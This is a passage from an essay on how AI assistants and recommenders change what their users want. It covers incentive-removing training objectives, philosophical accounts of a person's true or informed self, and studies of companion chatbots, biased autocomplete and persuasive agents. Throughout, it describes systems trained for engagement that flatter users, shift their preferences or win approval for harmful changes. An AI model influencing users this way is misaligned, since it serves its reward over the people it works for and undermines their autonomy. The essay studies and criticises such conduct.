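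Developers can avoid this by restarting the comparison at every decision, as the path-specific method does. If the default begins from Tomás as he is today, his uninfluenced self is also a nurse. Farquhar and colleagues criticise an earlier method, context swapping, partly because it doesn't restart the comparison in this way. It moves AI systems between groups of users so that a system doesn't stay to benefit from the changes it makes, but it lets the groups drift apart. It also returns systems to the same groups every few rounds, so it weakens the incentive to change users' preferences but doesn't remove it. In the simulated recommender, context swapping slowed the drift in users' preferences at first but led to more of it later.

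Restarting excuses whatever the assistant has already done, but it needn't encourage the assistant to do it again. The method still scores each action as if it had changed nobody, so the assistant can't plan to change Tomás today and benefit from the change tomorrow.

The developers can, though. A company could train an assistant for engagement, let it influence users for a year, and then switch to a path-specific objective that takes the changed users as its baseline. To catch this, an auditor would need the longer comparison, with the people those users would have been without the product. The earlier study by Carroll and colleagues suggests how to use it. They would flag a recommender for investigation if the changes it causes are very different from changes that designers have some reason to trust, and they accept that some flagged changes will be harmless. If Tomás were flagged, for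 example, an auditor could talk to him and find nothing wrong.

### Who can overrule Ines

If the Ines without an assistant were the true one, her preferences could overrule those of the actual Ines. The actual Ines might ask for a conversation tonight, which she values at 9, and the assistant would refuse because the true Ines values it at only 2. A safeguard needn't let one set of preferences overrule the other. It determines what the assistant gets credit for in training, and developers could give no credit for the time Ines spends on conversations she asks for. The assistant would then gain nothing by getting her to ask for more of them, though developers would need another way to judge whether the conversations were good.

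Understood in this way, the standard survives most of the objections. The default can be one of several, full of old influences and a poor description of the user, and the assistant can still have nothing to gain by changing her. But the assistant must be unable to influence the default, which is hard to ensure once it is talking to everyone she knows. Even an assistant with no motive to change what the user wants may do harm, as Derek's did when it made him miserable.

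### Better-informed selves

People who want a true self as the standard may look for a better candidate than the uninfluenced one. On full-information theories of well-being, what is good for someone is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood her situation and the lives open to her. Norlin (1995), in a review of a paper by the philosopher Connie Rosati, explains that this person must grasp those lives imaginatively as well as intellectually. If Ines knew what it was like to spend her evenings with this assistant, with a rival's and with no AI at all, she could judge much better what the hour was worth.

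Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) is a related proposal in AI research. Roughly, an AI should do what people would want with more knowledge and quicker minds, if they were closer to who they wish to be and had developed further in one another's company. Yudkowsky was writing about humanity as a whole, but Carroll and colleagues note that the idea can apply to an individual. In their model it becomes the privileged-reward objective, under which the AI should choose the policy π that maximises

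E_π[ Σ R_θ*(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ], summed from t = 0 to H − 1.

Here θ* is the ideal state of mind, which no real person is likely to reach. A self in that state has been influenced far more than anyone ever is, unlike the uninfluenced self, which has been influenced less than the actual person.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), the philosopher Sobel doubted that anyone could gather the experience a fully informed self would need. Part of the experience of living in an isolated religious community is not knowing how other people live, so someone who remembers other lives can't experience that one as its members do. She could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it is unclear why a jumble of memories would make her a good judge. Sobel also worried that a vastly better-informed self might see an ordinary life much as we see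 a life with severe brain damage, and give poor advice about how to live it.

Rosati objects that what is good for someone has to connect with what she cares about. After absorbing all those lives, the ideal adviser may care about things that mean nothing to Ines. Rosati also argues that these theories identify a person with her current motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals can count among her motives. If Ines would like to be more sociable, for example, her informed self can take that into account. This is a good answer for the ideals Ines already has, but the adviser may still care about things that mean nothing to her.

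The philosopher Peter Railton asks what a person's informed self would want her actual self to want, which keeps the advice about her. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the informed self can't reasonably recommend a desire unless the person has a rational way to acquire it. Its advice therefore depends on what it could reliably explain to her. This makes the informed self more like an ordinary adviser and less able to settle once and for all what is good for her.

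It is also harder than it seems to explain why being informed should give a self authority. A passage quoted in an online discussion of Sobel's paper, *Against utilitarianism*, points out that most defenders of ideal selves can't give the natural answer, that an informed judge is more accurate. They think the ideal self's response makes something good for a person, not that it detects goodness that was already there. The discussion leaves open whether this is a problem for coherent extrapolated volition.

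For an AI assistant, a more practical question is where the idealising should start. If developers start from Ines as she is, an assistant that changes her may also change her ideal self, which would restore its motive for changing her. If they start from an uninfluenced Ines, they have to choose a default again. The choice would stop mattering if all her possible selves agreed once they were well informed. For example, if the figures of 2, 6 and 9 all became 5, the hour would be worth its cost of 4 whichever Ines the developers started from. If the figures became 3, 6 and 8, the verdict would still depend on the default.

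### Asking several uninfluenced selves

Developers can look for agreement among a person's possible selves without idealising any of them. They could list trustworthy defaults and let the assistant act only if the person's self under each default would prefer the action to being left alone. Hausman's vegetarian would turn down the steak whatever the menu looked like, so any menu would show this preference. The choice of default matters only for preferences that vary with it, and those are a poor basis for influencing anybody.

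Under this rule, the assistant wouldn't suggest the nightly hour to Ines if the list included the self she would have had with no assistant. The rule can still be less restrictive than ParetoUD, which would let the conspiracy theorist Bob might have become veto a course on checking sources. Suppose Bob would have kept his original preferences with a chronological feed, a human librarian or no recommender at all. Every self on that list would welcome the course, so the AI could offer it.

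Averaging the selves, which may seem simpler, is safe only if the AI can't influence any of them. Carroll and colleagues trained a recommender on three equally weighted scores, one of which came from the user's current preferences. For Ines, the average of −2, 2 and 5 is about 1.7. If flattery raised the value of the hour to 20, the average would rise to about 5.3, so the assistant would still have a third of its original motive to flatter her.

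Another possibility is to choose the action that takes the fewest points from whichever self loses most. With the two defaults in Ines's case, the actions tie, because suggesting the hour takes 2 points from the self with no assistant and staying silent takes 2 from the self with the rival's assistant. Carroll and colleagues expect problems with rules of this kind because the rules compare points between different states of mind, and somebody could always set the comparison to favour manipulation.

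Somebody also has to decide which defaults go on the list. A long list could block nearly everything, while a short one might leave out the self that would have objected. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an assistant with standards suited to its role, which the people affected would negotiate, instead of with anyone's preferences. The same people could also negotiate the defaults. They might agree, for example, to compare an AI companion with an evening class and with no companion, but never with the most addictive product on the market.

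They may not always find a default they can agree on. Carroll and colleagues think designers should be especially cautious about influence when it is hard to say what the AI's absence would mean. For Ines, that could mean leaving it to her to start the conversation.

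## Whether it matters who caused the change, and why

Even if Ines starts all the conversations, her assistant can influence her during them. Tomás wasn't looking for a new vocation when his assistant's chance remark led him to the hospital. He could have heard the same remark from a friend, read it in a novel, or missed a bus and spent twenty minutes in front of a poster asking for volunteers. He might now be the same nurse, with the same love of the work. If that love is less his own because an AI prompted it, there must be a relevant difference between the AI and the friend, the novel or the poster.

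Pettigrew points out that nobody creates their ends entirely by themselves. People choose some ends in light of ends they already have, and the earliest came from their families, their friends, the media and the society around them. Many liberals therefore ask only that people endorse their ends after reflecting on them and on how they formed, rather than that people create those ends themselves. But the Happy Parent would endorse fatherhood after the government had nudged him into it, so this requirement can't explain what was wrong with the nudge.

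Pettigrew argues that the government has too much power over its citizens to be allowed to shape their ends. He compares such nudges to a government putting party propaganda into schools. A friend who talked the man into adopting might change him just as much, but wouldn't have that kind of power.

### Ends people would have set anyway

This argument is aimed at one kind of paternalism. A means paternalist helps people towards ends they already have, while an ends paternalist will also push them towards ends he thinks are better. It is less obvious what a means paternalist should do when someone hasn't settled his ends, like a man who has never considered how much weight to give the father he might become. The strictest means paternalist would leave him alone. A more permissive one would nudge him only towards the choice he would have made if he had thought about it, and the most permissive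 would let the nudger decide.

Pettigrew objects only to letting the nudger decide. If the man, given time, would have set his weights in favour of staying child-free, a government that nudged him into adopting before he had set them would be choosing his ends for him. If he would have favoured adoption anyway, the government is much more constrained, because it can only lead him to a choice he would have favoured himself.

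The evidence about what he would have chosen without the nudge would mostly be statistics on what similar people choose. Some may feel that this treats him as a product of his age and income. Pettigrew replies that we can predict someone will choose an hour of pleasure over an hour of pain without denying that they choose freely. One might still worry that the nudge gives him the same goal without the reasons of his own that would have led him to adopt.

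An AI company could have better evidence than a government, including years of a user's conversations, but it would be judging its own conduct. If it profits from the evenings Ines spends with her assistant, it has a motive to conclude that she would have come to want them anyway, and she has no easy way to check that conclusion.

### From governments to companies

Pettigrew suggests that the worry may extend to any actor with very significant power over someone's life. AI companies may not have that much power, since they can't tax or imprison their users, who can always cancel. Churches, charities and newspapers openly try to change what people care about, and few of us would forbid it.

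*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) offers a way to tell when a company's power resembles a government's. It finds that the risk to human rights is greatest when people need a service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and users have no effective way to get them reviewed. Walter's companion comes close to meeting these conditions, because he has hardly anyone else to talk to, no rival product has three years of his stories, and he can't tell why it steers conversations the way it does. A recipe app from an equally large company would raise much less concern.

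Competition might still keep companies in check. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) argues that under enough market pressure companies will make their systems safer voluntarily, and that self-regulation works especially well when users can see the improvement. It also warns against assuming that governments would do better. The argument is reasonable for wrong answers or crashes, but weaker here, because a product that has changed what its customers want may leave them satisfied, and satisfied customers don't complain or switch. Even dissatisfied customers can do little alone, according to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), which suggests that organised users might have more say.

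Liberals and libertarians can object on principle to governments shaping people's goals, or they can object because such power is likely to end badly by the standards people already have. The practical objection applies to companies more easily than the principled one does. *The Closing Window* (2026) expects AI companies to lobby against restraints on AI, and warns that they may use their own systems to turn public opinion in favour of continued development. An assistant that gradually made its users favour light regulation would be shaping the political judgement that is supposed to restrain its maker, which is quite close to party propaganda in schools.

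*Digital Domination* (2025) applies the republican idea of freedom to AI. On this view, people are unfree when they are subject to a power they can't hold to account, even if it treats them kindly. The paper proposes giving users some control in return, including explanations of why a system recommends something and easier ways to override it.

The argument from power helps explain what a company may not do to its users, but it doesn't settle whose preferences count afterwards. The father the government nudged into adopting now loves his child, and the government's overreach is no reason to disregard his wish to keep the child.

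### Means and side effects

Tomás's assistant differs from a friend partly in its power, but it also matters whether changing Tomás served a purpose of the system. If developers reward an assistant for the time users spend with it, and it changes users' tastes so that they spend more time with it, the change is a means to its reward. If an assistant answers a question about hospitals and the answer happens to lead someone to a vocation, the change is a side effect.

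Farquhar and colleagues treat an influence as intentional if the system has an incentive to control something and does influence it. This test doesn't require anything like a human intention inside the system. A path-specific objective removes the incentive, but a love of jazz that Finley acquired as a side effect might feel exactly the same as one the system had an incentive to produce, and take up just as many hours.

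The distinction matters for blame. Developers who reward a system for making people more predictable are responsible for the manipulation this encourages, even if they never wanted it. They can also be at fault in a different way, by being negligent about side effects, especially once they know about them.

Knowing who caused a change, and why, also helps to predict harm. Like the puzzle box Farquhar and colleagues describe, a person's preferences may withstand much accidental influence but still give way to a system that benefits from finding their weak points.

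Two cases in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) make it hard to believe that a preference is alien because a manipulator produced it. Sally and Natalie are kind women who each wake up with a murderer's values. Psychologists implanted Sally's during the night, while a freak electromagnetic storm produced Natalie's. Each woman then kills a neighbour. Many people will think that neither is responsible, although nobody manipulated Natalie.

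In another pair of cases, a man called Mac is driving with a machine that can rewrite people's values. A coffee cup falls on the button, and the machine turns Claudia, a passenger on a passing bus, into a killer. In one version she is a stranger to Mac, and in the other she is the person he was on his way to manipulate. De Marco and Cyr find it strange to excuse her in only one version, as some theories would.

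The opposing intuition is strongest in one of Mele's cases. A goddess designs a human embryo, knowing that it will grow into a man who performs a certain act thirty years later. Nothing bypasses his judgement, yet many people think him less responsible than an identical man whom nobody designed. De Marco and Cyr conclude that every approach has some counterintuitive result. These cases concern responsibility for actions, and most are far more extreme than anything an assistant does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* distinguishes such "global" manipulation, which reprograms most of a person's mind, from ordinary manipulation.

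Still, the philosopher Gideon Yaffe noticed that a manipulator who wants a particular result keeps track of it and puts the victim back on course if she strays, so fewer lives remain open to her. His point applies well to AI. De Marco and Cyr object that this can't be the whole explanation, because a manipulator might die as soon as he had implanted the new values. But an assistant that its user talks to every day is still there after the change. If Finley tires of jazz, a company whose recommender makes money from the obsession has a reason to revive it, whereas the friend who took Finley to a concert may barely notice.

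Garnett (2015), in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, treats a similar idea as a matter of degree. A person is more subject to someone else's will the more strongly she would reject the other's intention, the more the influence raises the probability of the intended result, and the more specific that result is. Suppose a friend's enthusiasm raises Finley's chance of loving jazz from 10 to 20 percent, and a recommender raises it from 10 to 90. The recommender has much more control than the friend by the second measure, but it may have less by the third if its reward depends only on Finley watching something and jazz was simply what worked.

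### Reasoning well towards someone else's ends

Parmer (2022), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that nudges need not bypass people's reasoning, though critics often complain that they do. Many nudges work through sensible rules of thumb, such as taking the first option that is good enough. Someone who follows this rule judges the option by her own standards, and she can drop the rule if she expects to find something much better or distrusts whoever arranged the options. Parmer adds that researchers still need to test how reliably people do this.

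But good reasoning doesn't rule out manipulation. Parmer imagines a grocer who puts his most profitable snacks by the entrance and better ones, at the same price, by the tills. Suppose a shopper is content with any snack worth at least 5 to her. She picks up one worth 6 at the door and later sees one worth 8. If the effort of going back to return the first would take 3 off the value of switching, she does best to keep the one she has. She has reasoned well throughout, yet she buys the snack the grocer wanted her to buy.

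Parmer thinks that requiring authentic motives wouldn't protect the woman the grocer manipulates. The grocer's plan works better if her motives are authentic, because she then has no wish to resist them. All her motives could therefore pass a historical test of authenticity even though the grocer manipulated her.

The shopper loses only 2 points, and many people would call the grocer's layout ordinary business. Repetition makes the case more serious. *Constructive Alignment* reports that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. If Ines asks her assistant for ideas for the evening and it always lists a conversation with itself first, she may reasonably accept because that is good enough. After a year, she may prefer it to anything else. Each of her choices was sensible, but the assistant kept listing that option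 first because doing so served the company's interests.

### Governing influence openly

Ines's assistant has to list something first. *Constructive Alignment* makes the general point that any design makes some actions easier than others and, over time, affects what people want. Kanwal and Tran, who wrote the paper, therefore regard influence as unavoidable and not bad in itself. They would let an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only within openly stated limits on how it may change that person.

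One is the limit on the size and speed of preference change. The others work as follows:

- **Inner coherence:** the conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values, added up over time, must stay below a set level.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person's dissatisfaction with what happened, judged from their final state of mind, must also stay below a set level.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors that affect the person's preferences must not, on average, grow.
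- **Empowerment:** the less certain the AI is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The proposal also separates what the algorithm does from how its designers present it, which makes it easier to say who is responsible for a change. It would hold more influential systems to higher standards.

The strongest objection is that a thorough conversion can satisfy the tests meant to detect it. Suppose the conflict between Alice's cravings and her concern for her health measures 8 a day, and the permitted total over 100 days is 300. An assistant that keeps reminding her of her health leaves the total at 800 and fails. One that calms her concern on the first day, so that the conflict falls to 1, brings the total to about 100 and passes. The final Alice is also satisfied, so this assistant passes the endorsement test too. The limit on factual error would stop it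 from telling her that burgers are harmless, but it may only have made her care less about her health.

The limit on preference change could still protect her, depending on how much change it allows and what baseline it uses. *Constructive Alignment* deliberately leaves these choices open. It grants that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, and that designers have to decide which changes are improvements. Its defenders can fairly say that stating such decisions is better than hiding them in a product.

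Stating the limits doesn't settle who should set them. If the company does, it decides how far it may shape its users' goals, which raises Pettigrew's worry again. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes a similar point about the rules that companies write for their models' behaviour. Such rules may improve procedure, but they lack a credible link to any political community, so the paper calls for binding public law and ways for the people affected to contest the rules.

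### When approval is still evidence

Whoever sets the limits will want to know what users think of the changes in themselves. An AI may have helped to form the people who answer, but that doesn't make their answers worthless. What matters is whether they would have answered differently if the change had been bad for them. In the language of probability,

odds after approval = odds before × P(approval if the change was good) / P(approval if it was bad).

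Suppose a change is as likely to be good as bad, and people approve of 95 percent of good changes. If they also approve of 90 percent of bad ones, approval raises the probability that the change was good only from 50 to 51 percent. If they approve of just 30 percent of bad ones, it rises to 76 percent. (Someone who thinks that approval is what makes a change good will reject this calculation, because approval then isn't evidence of anything further.)

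The difference between means and side effects affects how much authority the later self has. An AI that gains from approval has a reason to win it for bad changes too, which moves the 30 towards the 90. A friend or a novel may also change the standards a person judges by, but usually doesn't keep adjusting them day after day until she approves.

The approval is better evidence if it rests on something the AI didn't shape. Garnett's account of freedom includes this requirement. He holds that a person isn't subject to someone else's will if she can understand what they intend and how they mean to achieve it, and wouldn't reject it if she knew, provided her acceptance isn't itself a result of such subjection. The smoker who hires a hypnotist meets these conditions. To meet them, an assistant's user would need to know what the assistant was doing and what its maker stood to gain, and to judge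 this by standards that didn't come from the assistant.

Those standards don't all have to predate the AI. Tomás judges nursing partly by what he has learned from patients, colleagues and night shifts, none of which his assistant arranged. It also helps if he has rejected some of the assistant's other suggestions, because someone who approves of every change may be unable to reject one.

An AI can even improve the evidence by teaching people to criticise it. Garnett contrasts a school that drills its pupils in fixed doctrines with one that teaches them to question what they learn. Teachers at the second school have less control over their pupils because they can't reliably predict what the pupils will eventually believe. Garnett also warns that a manipulator with enough foresight could leave someone open-minded and still know what they would come to believe. This warning matters more as AI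 systems get better at predicting people.

Alice's approval does badly by these standards. Her assistant gained from her satisfaction, and it changed the concern for her health that she would have used to judge it. Her approval would carry more weight if she still had that concern.

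## Whether people endorse the changes AI makes in them

How much Alice's approval is worth depends partly on how often people approve of changes that are bad for them. Some early evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during about a week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, Claude models rather than people graded the conversations.

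Sharma and colleagues count a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are inauthentic, or their actions don't fit their values. A value judgement is inauthentic if it doesn't match the deeper principles that normally guide the person. In their example, someone knows that a local forest is ecologically important but, while talking to an AI, comes under unconscious pressure to accept that economic needs should override protecting it. The person's beliefs about the forest are still true, but their value judgement no longer reflects what matters to them.

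This definition favours the earlier self because it measures a new judgement against values the person already had. It works well while the person still holds those values. If a year of such conversations left the person no longer caring about forests, the judgement would match their present values, and someone would have to decide which set of values to measure it against.

### Approval and regret

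A transcript rarely reveals what somebody values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion. A conversation has this potential for value judgements when the user hands moral questions over to the AI, for example by asking it to decide whether a partner is a bad person. Severe potential was rare, and even the most common kind, which concerns false beliefs, appeared in only about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were much riskier than most. About 8 percent of them had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

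To find out whether users liked such conversations, the researchers took a second sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, value judgements or actions.

Users gave far fewer thumbs up than average to conversations in which they had acted on Claude's words and regretted it. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written. The researchers' summaries of these conversations include remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". But conversations in which users had adopted a false belief still got more thumbs up than average. Most of those users kept the belief, although the consequences included lost money and damaged relationships.

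The low ratings are partly a product of the method. It identified messages that didn't fit the sender's values mainly by looking for regret, and people who regret a conversation tend to rate it badly. It would miss anyone who sent a message that fit their values just as poorly but was pleased with the reply. This weakens the evidence that acting on an AI's advice teaches people whether the advice was really theirs, a finding that would support the later self.

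The false beliefs are more informative because the researchers could identify them without waiting for the user to regret anything. Users who acted on a false belief usually kept believing it. The people who regretted their messages still had their own sense of how they talk to someone they love, and the message clashed with it, whereas someone converted to a conspiracy theory has no such clash to notice.

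The results also raise a difficulty for process views that rely on who started the process. When Claude gave moral verdicts, users had nearly always asked for them, and they rarely disputed them. Sharma and colleagues don't treat such deference as a problem in itself, since adults sometimes have good reason to defer. But a user who asks every evening whether her boyfriend is manipulating her has chosen the process freely and could stop at any time, and she may still end up with a judgement that isn't hers.

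In the main sample, the researchers found no user whose value judgement had clearly become inauthentic. They warn against taking much comfort from this, because their method detects such a change only if the user recognises it and says so in the same conversation. People can lose themselves in a relationship and realise it years later. A single transcript also can't show what someone valued before the conversation, or whether they still approve of any change a month later.

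### Choosing an AI after talking to one

In two of the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Afterwards, participants said which they would choose next time.

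Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1 percent would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a human. Even among people who had originally wanted a human, those who got an AI were more likely to choose an AI next time than those who got a human. Yet those who got an AI found it no more empathetic or enjoyable than other participants found their human partners. The AI got higher ratings than the humans on those measures only among people who had wanted an AI from the start.

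These figures seem to show an AI winning people over, but the group sizes suggest something else. About 68 percent of the people who talked to an AI had wanted one to begin with, so that group barely moved. Of those who talked to a human, about 62 percent had wanted an AI, and the figure then fell to 45.5 percent. Most of the gap therefore comes from people who warmed to humans after talking to one. (The comparison is slightly rough, because the second question specified a human "stranger".)

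Every participant in these experiments had a conversation, so the experiments can't show what participants would have preferred without either influence. Talking to no one also might not be a neutral default for someone in distress.

Some of the change looks like ordinary learning. People came away thinking the AI was more supportive than they had expected, or the human less judgemental. This counts against holding them to their first choice, which rested on guesses that five minutes of conversation could correct. It is a weaker reason to favour their second choice, because the human was a stranger with no training in giving support, and Walter's friends at the card club would have been harder for the AI to match.

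A longer study, which the researchers ran with OpenAI, lasted 28 days. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and the researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after, participants said whom they would want to talk to about personal issues, and they could name both an AI and a human:

| Topics of the daily conversations | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
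|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Their own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The people who kept to non-personal topics are a rough stand-in for the uninfluenced self, since they also used ChatGPT every day. They show how preferences develop over a month in similar people who don't confide in an AI. The people who discussed personal topics moved about 13 points further towards AI than this group did. An average like this could help a developer who wants to score a system by the preferences its users would otherwise have had. But the developer couldn't use it to tell which users changed, because nearly a third of the people who discussed personal topics would have chosen an AI at the start.

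Shi and colleagues also found that people whose AI more often validated their feelings were more likely to prefer an AI at the end. Alice's assistant soothed her in a similar way, but the finding is only a correlation. People who already liked confiding in an AI may have told it more about their feelings and so received more validation.

The results may not apply to everybody, because only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis. Many of the others had missed sessions or surveys. The researchers relied on what people said they would do and did not track whom they actually turned to. The figures also don't show whether people who would now choose an AI are glad to have changed in that way, which is the question that matters most for endorsement.

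### Wanting more and liking less

People can want something again without liking it much. The trials in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* measured both. The researchers made five versions of a language model, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that tried hard to bond with the user. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, and participants had a short conversation with it every weekday for four weeks.

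On the first day, participants rated the bond-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a scale of 100, than the versions that avoided a bond. By the twentieth conversation the gap was only 4 points, because people found the bond-seeking versions less engaging than before and the others more so. Yet participants' sadness when conversations ended rose over the month, and it rose faster with the bond-seeking versions. Users of those versions also ended up wanting future AI companionship about 6 points more than the others did, but their emotional health and social lives were no better.

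The researchers classified 23 percent of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. Some of these participants had used the bond-avoiding versions, so bond-seeking AI didn't cause the pattern in all of them. The researchers estimate that one additional person develops it for every 23 who use a bond-seeking version instead of a bond-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional. They measured wanting by sadness at parting, which jumped in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Some of that sadness may have been an ordinary dislike of endings.

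These results make it harder to let the later self decide. Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" test assumes that the later self makes one judgement, but a user who looks forward to her companion more each week while enjoying it less has made two that conflict. A company that counts returning customers will record a success, though it might record a failure if it asked them how much they enjoyed their time with the companion. But the trials also give a reason to ask people late instead of early, because first-day ratings would have led developers to overestimate how much people would like the warm versions after a month.

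A smaller trial found that using a companion chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike tended to say that it had helped their relationships more, but they scored no better on a separate questionnaire about their social lives.

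That mismatch suggests that people may credit a chatbot with benefits they haven't had. The evidence isn't strong, because only 78 chatbot users completed the trial and a modest benefit could easily go undetected in a group that small. Both measures were also self-reports, and a user might be right about a change that the questionnaire was too general to detect.

Four weeks after the trial ended, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had kept using the chatbot or playing the word game. Only 22 percent of the chatbot users who replied had continued, against 62 percent of the word-game players. Most people had no trouble leaving Replika after three weeks, whatever it had changed in them. Former users like these would be good people to ask whether they endorse those changes because, like Elsa after she left the cult, they have had time away from the influence they are judging.

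### Opinions that feel like one's own

An AI that suggests how to finish a sentence is easier to overlook than an AI companion. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant that was biased for or against social media. They were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without AI, and they were also more likely to say that they held that opinion.

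*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports the same kind of shift in two further experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most participants didn't realise that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them.

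One explanation is that the assistant changes what writers spend their effort on. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes people who stop searching their memories for ideas and instead judge and develop the ones the AI suggests. They are still thinking, so the AI's influence might not count as bypassing their judgement under Mele's test. They are more like Parmer's shopper, who reasoned well about the snacks the grocer had put by the door.

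People do notice some effects. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that people who relied heavily on a language model to write essays were more likely to say that the essay wasn't in their voice. Heavy use also led to nearly 70 percent more essays that took no side on the question. People may find it easier to spot a sentence they would never write than an opinion they would not otherwise have held.

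People can easily be led to defend a choice they never made, which psychologists call choice blindness. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. They sometimes used sleight of hand to give participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Some who missed a swap explained their choice by pointing to features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

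People can be tricked about their moral opinions as well as about less important choices, such as which stranger's face they prefer. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg used a trick questionnaire that reversed some of people's answers after they had filled it in. Most people accepted at least one reversed answer, and many argued for the opposite of what they had marked minutes before. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson and colleagues found that misleading people about which faces they had chosen could change their later choices. When participants saw the same faces again, they more often picked the ones they wrongly believed they had chosen.

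If endorsement can create a preference in this way, an assistant could change what Ines wants by asking for her approval. It could remark that she has always liked their evening talks and ask what she enjoys about them. Her reasons would be sincere, and she might want the talks more after giving them.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 experts in causal inference, the study of cause and effect in data, to analyse a dataset with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At several points the experts had to choose between two defensible options. The researchers had tossed a coin to decide which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The experts made the choices themselves and remembered them well, but on the analytical decisions they chose the option the agent favoured 86 percent of the time. More than half rated the final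 recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

The experts heard honest arguments and could reject them, so the agent's method would satisfy most process views. Both options were defensible, so the experts may not have chosen badly. But if the coin had landed the other way, most would presumably have made the opposite choice and defended it just as readily. Their sense of ownership, like the approval of Sunstein's employee, is therefore poor evidence for one option over the other.

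Christman's test would be to tell the experts that a coin toss chose the argument they heard, then ask whether they felt alienated from their conclusions. Many might reasonably say no, because a good argument is still good if it was chosen by chance. Letting a second agent argue the other side would reveal more. An expert who then kept her first conclusion would have better grounds for calling it her own, and one who switched would have learned that she didn't hold it firmly.

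### Changes of mind without an AI

Some people would have changed their minds without AI. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, researchers asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the comparisons over three to five sessions within two weeks. Although no AI had tried to persuade them, people changed their answer to the same comparison 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, and more often when the comparison was hard.

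Researchers who run a simple before-and-after study could easily mistake this wavering for influence. Suppose somebody gives her usual answer 90 percent of the time. If researchers ask her once before she uses an AI and once afterwards, her two answers will differ 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even if the AI has had no effect. Random assignment solves this problem for groups, as in the month-long study with OpenAI, but to detect a change in one person, researchers have to ask her more than once both before and after.

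The wavering also weakens the case for deferring to the earlier self. An assistant that holds Ines to what she said in March may be holding her to something she said only because she had slept badly. The risk is greatest on hard questions, where people are also most likely to want an AI's help.

Some participants relied more and more on the one or two facts about a patient that mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they really thought, which would be a reason to follow their later answers, or they may just have been getting tired. Their choices look the same either way, so anyone who wants to judge a preference by how it formed has to ask people for their reasons. But those reasons may not reveal where a preference came from, since some experts repeated their agent's arguments as their own.

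A better study of endorsement would ask people several times, before they used the AI, what they wanted, which changes in themselves they would welcome and which methods they would accept. The researchers would then randomly assign some people to use the AI and others not to. At the end, the researchers would ask the users whether they were glad of any change. They would ask again after a month without the AI, once the users had seen how it had influenced them and what its maker had gained.

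Each stage would test a different reason to trust a person's judgment of the changes. If people's early statements about which changes they would welcome predicted which ones they were later glad of, developers could rely more on the earlier self. If people still approved after both the month away and the disclosure, it would be hard to dismiss their approval as the AI's product. If they still approved after the month away but not after the disclosure, this would show that they cared how they had been changed, though their satisfaction had hidden it.

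Such a study would also need to last far longer than the three or four weeks that people spent talking to an AI in the Replika trial, the trials of bond-seeking AI and the study with OpenAI. Walter's change took three years, and Tomás's took ten.
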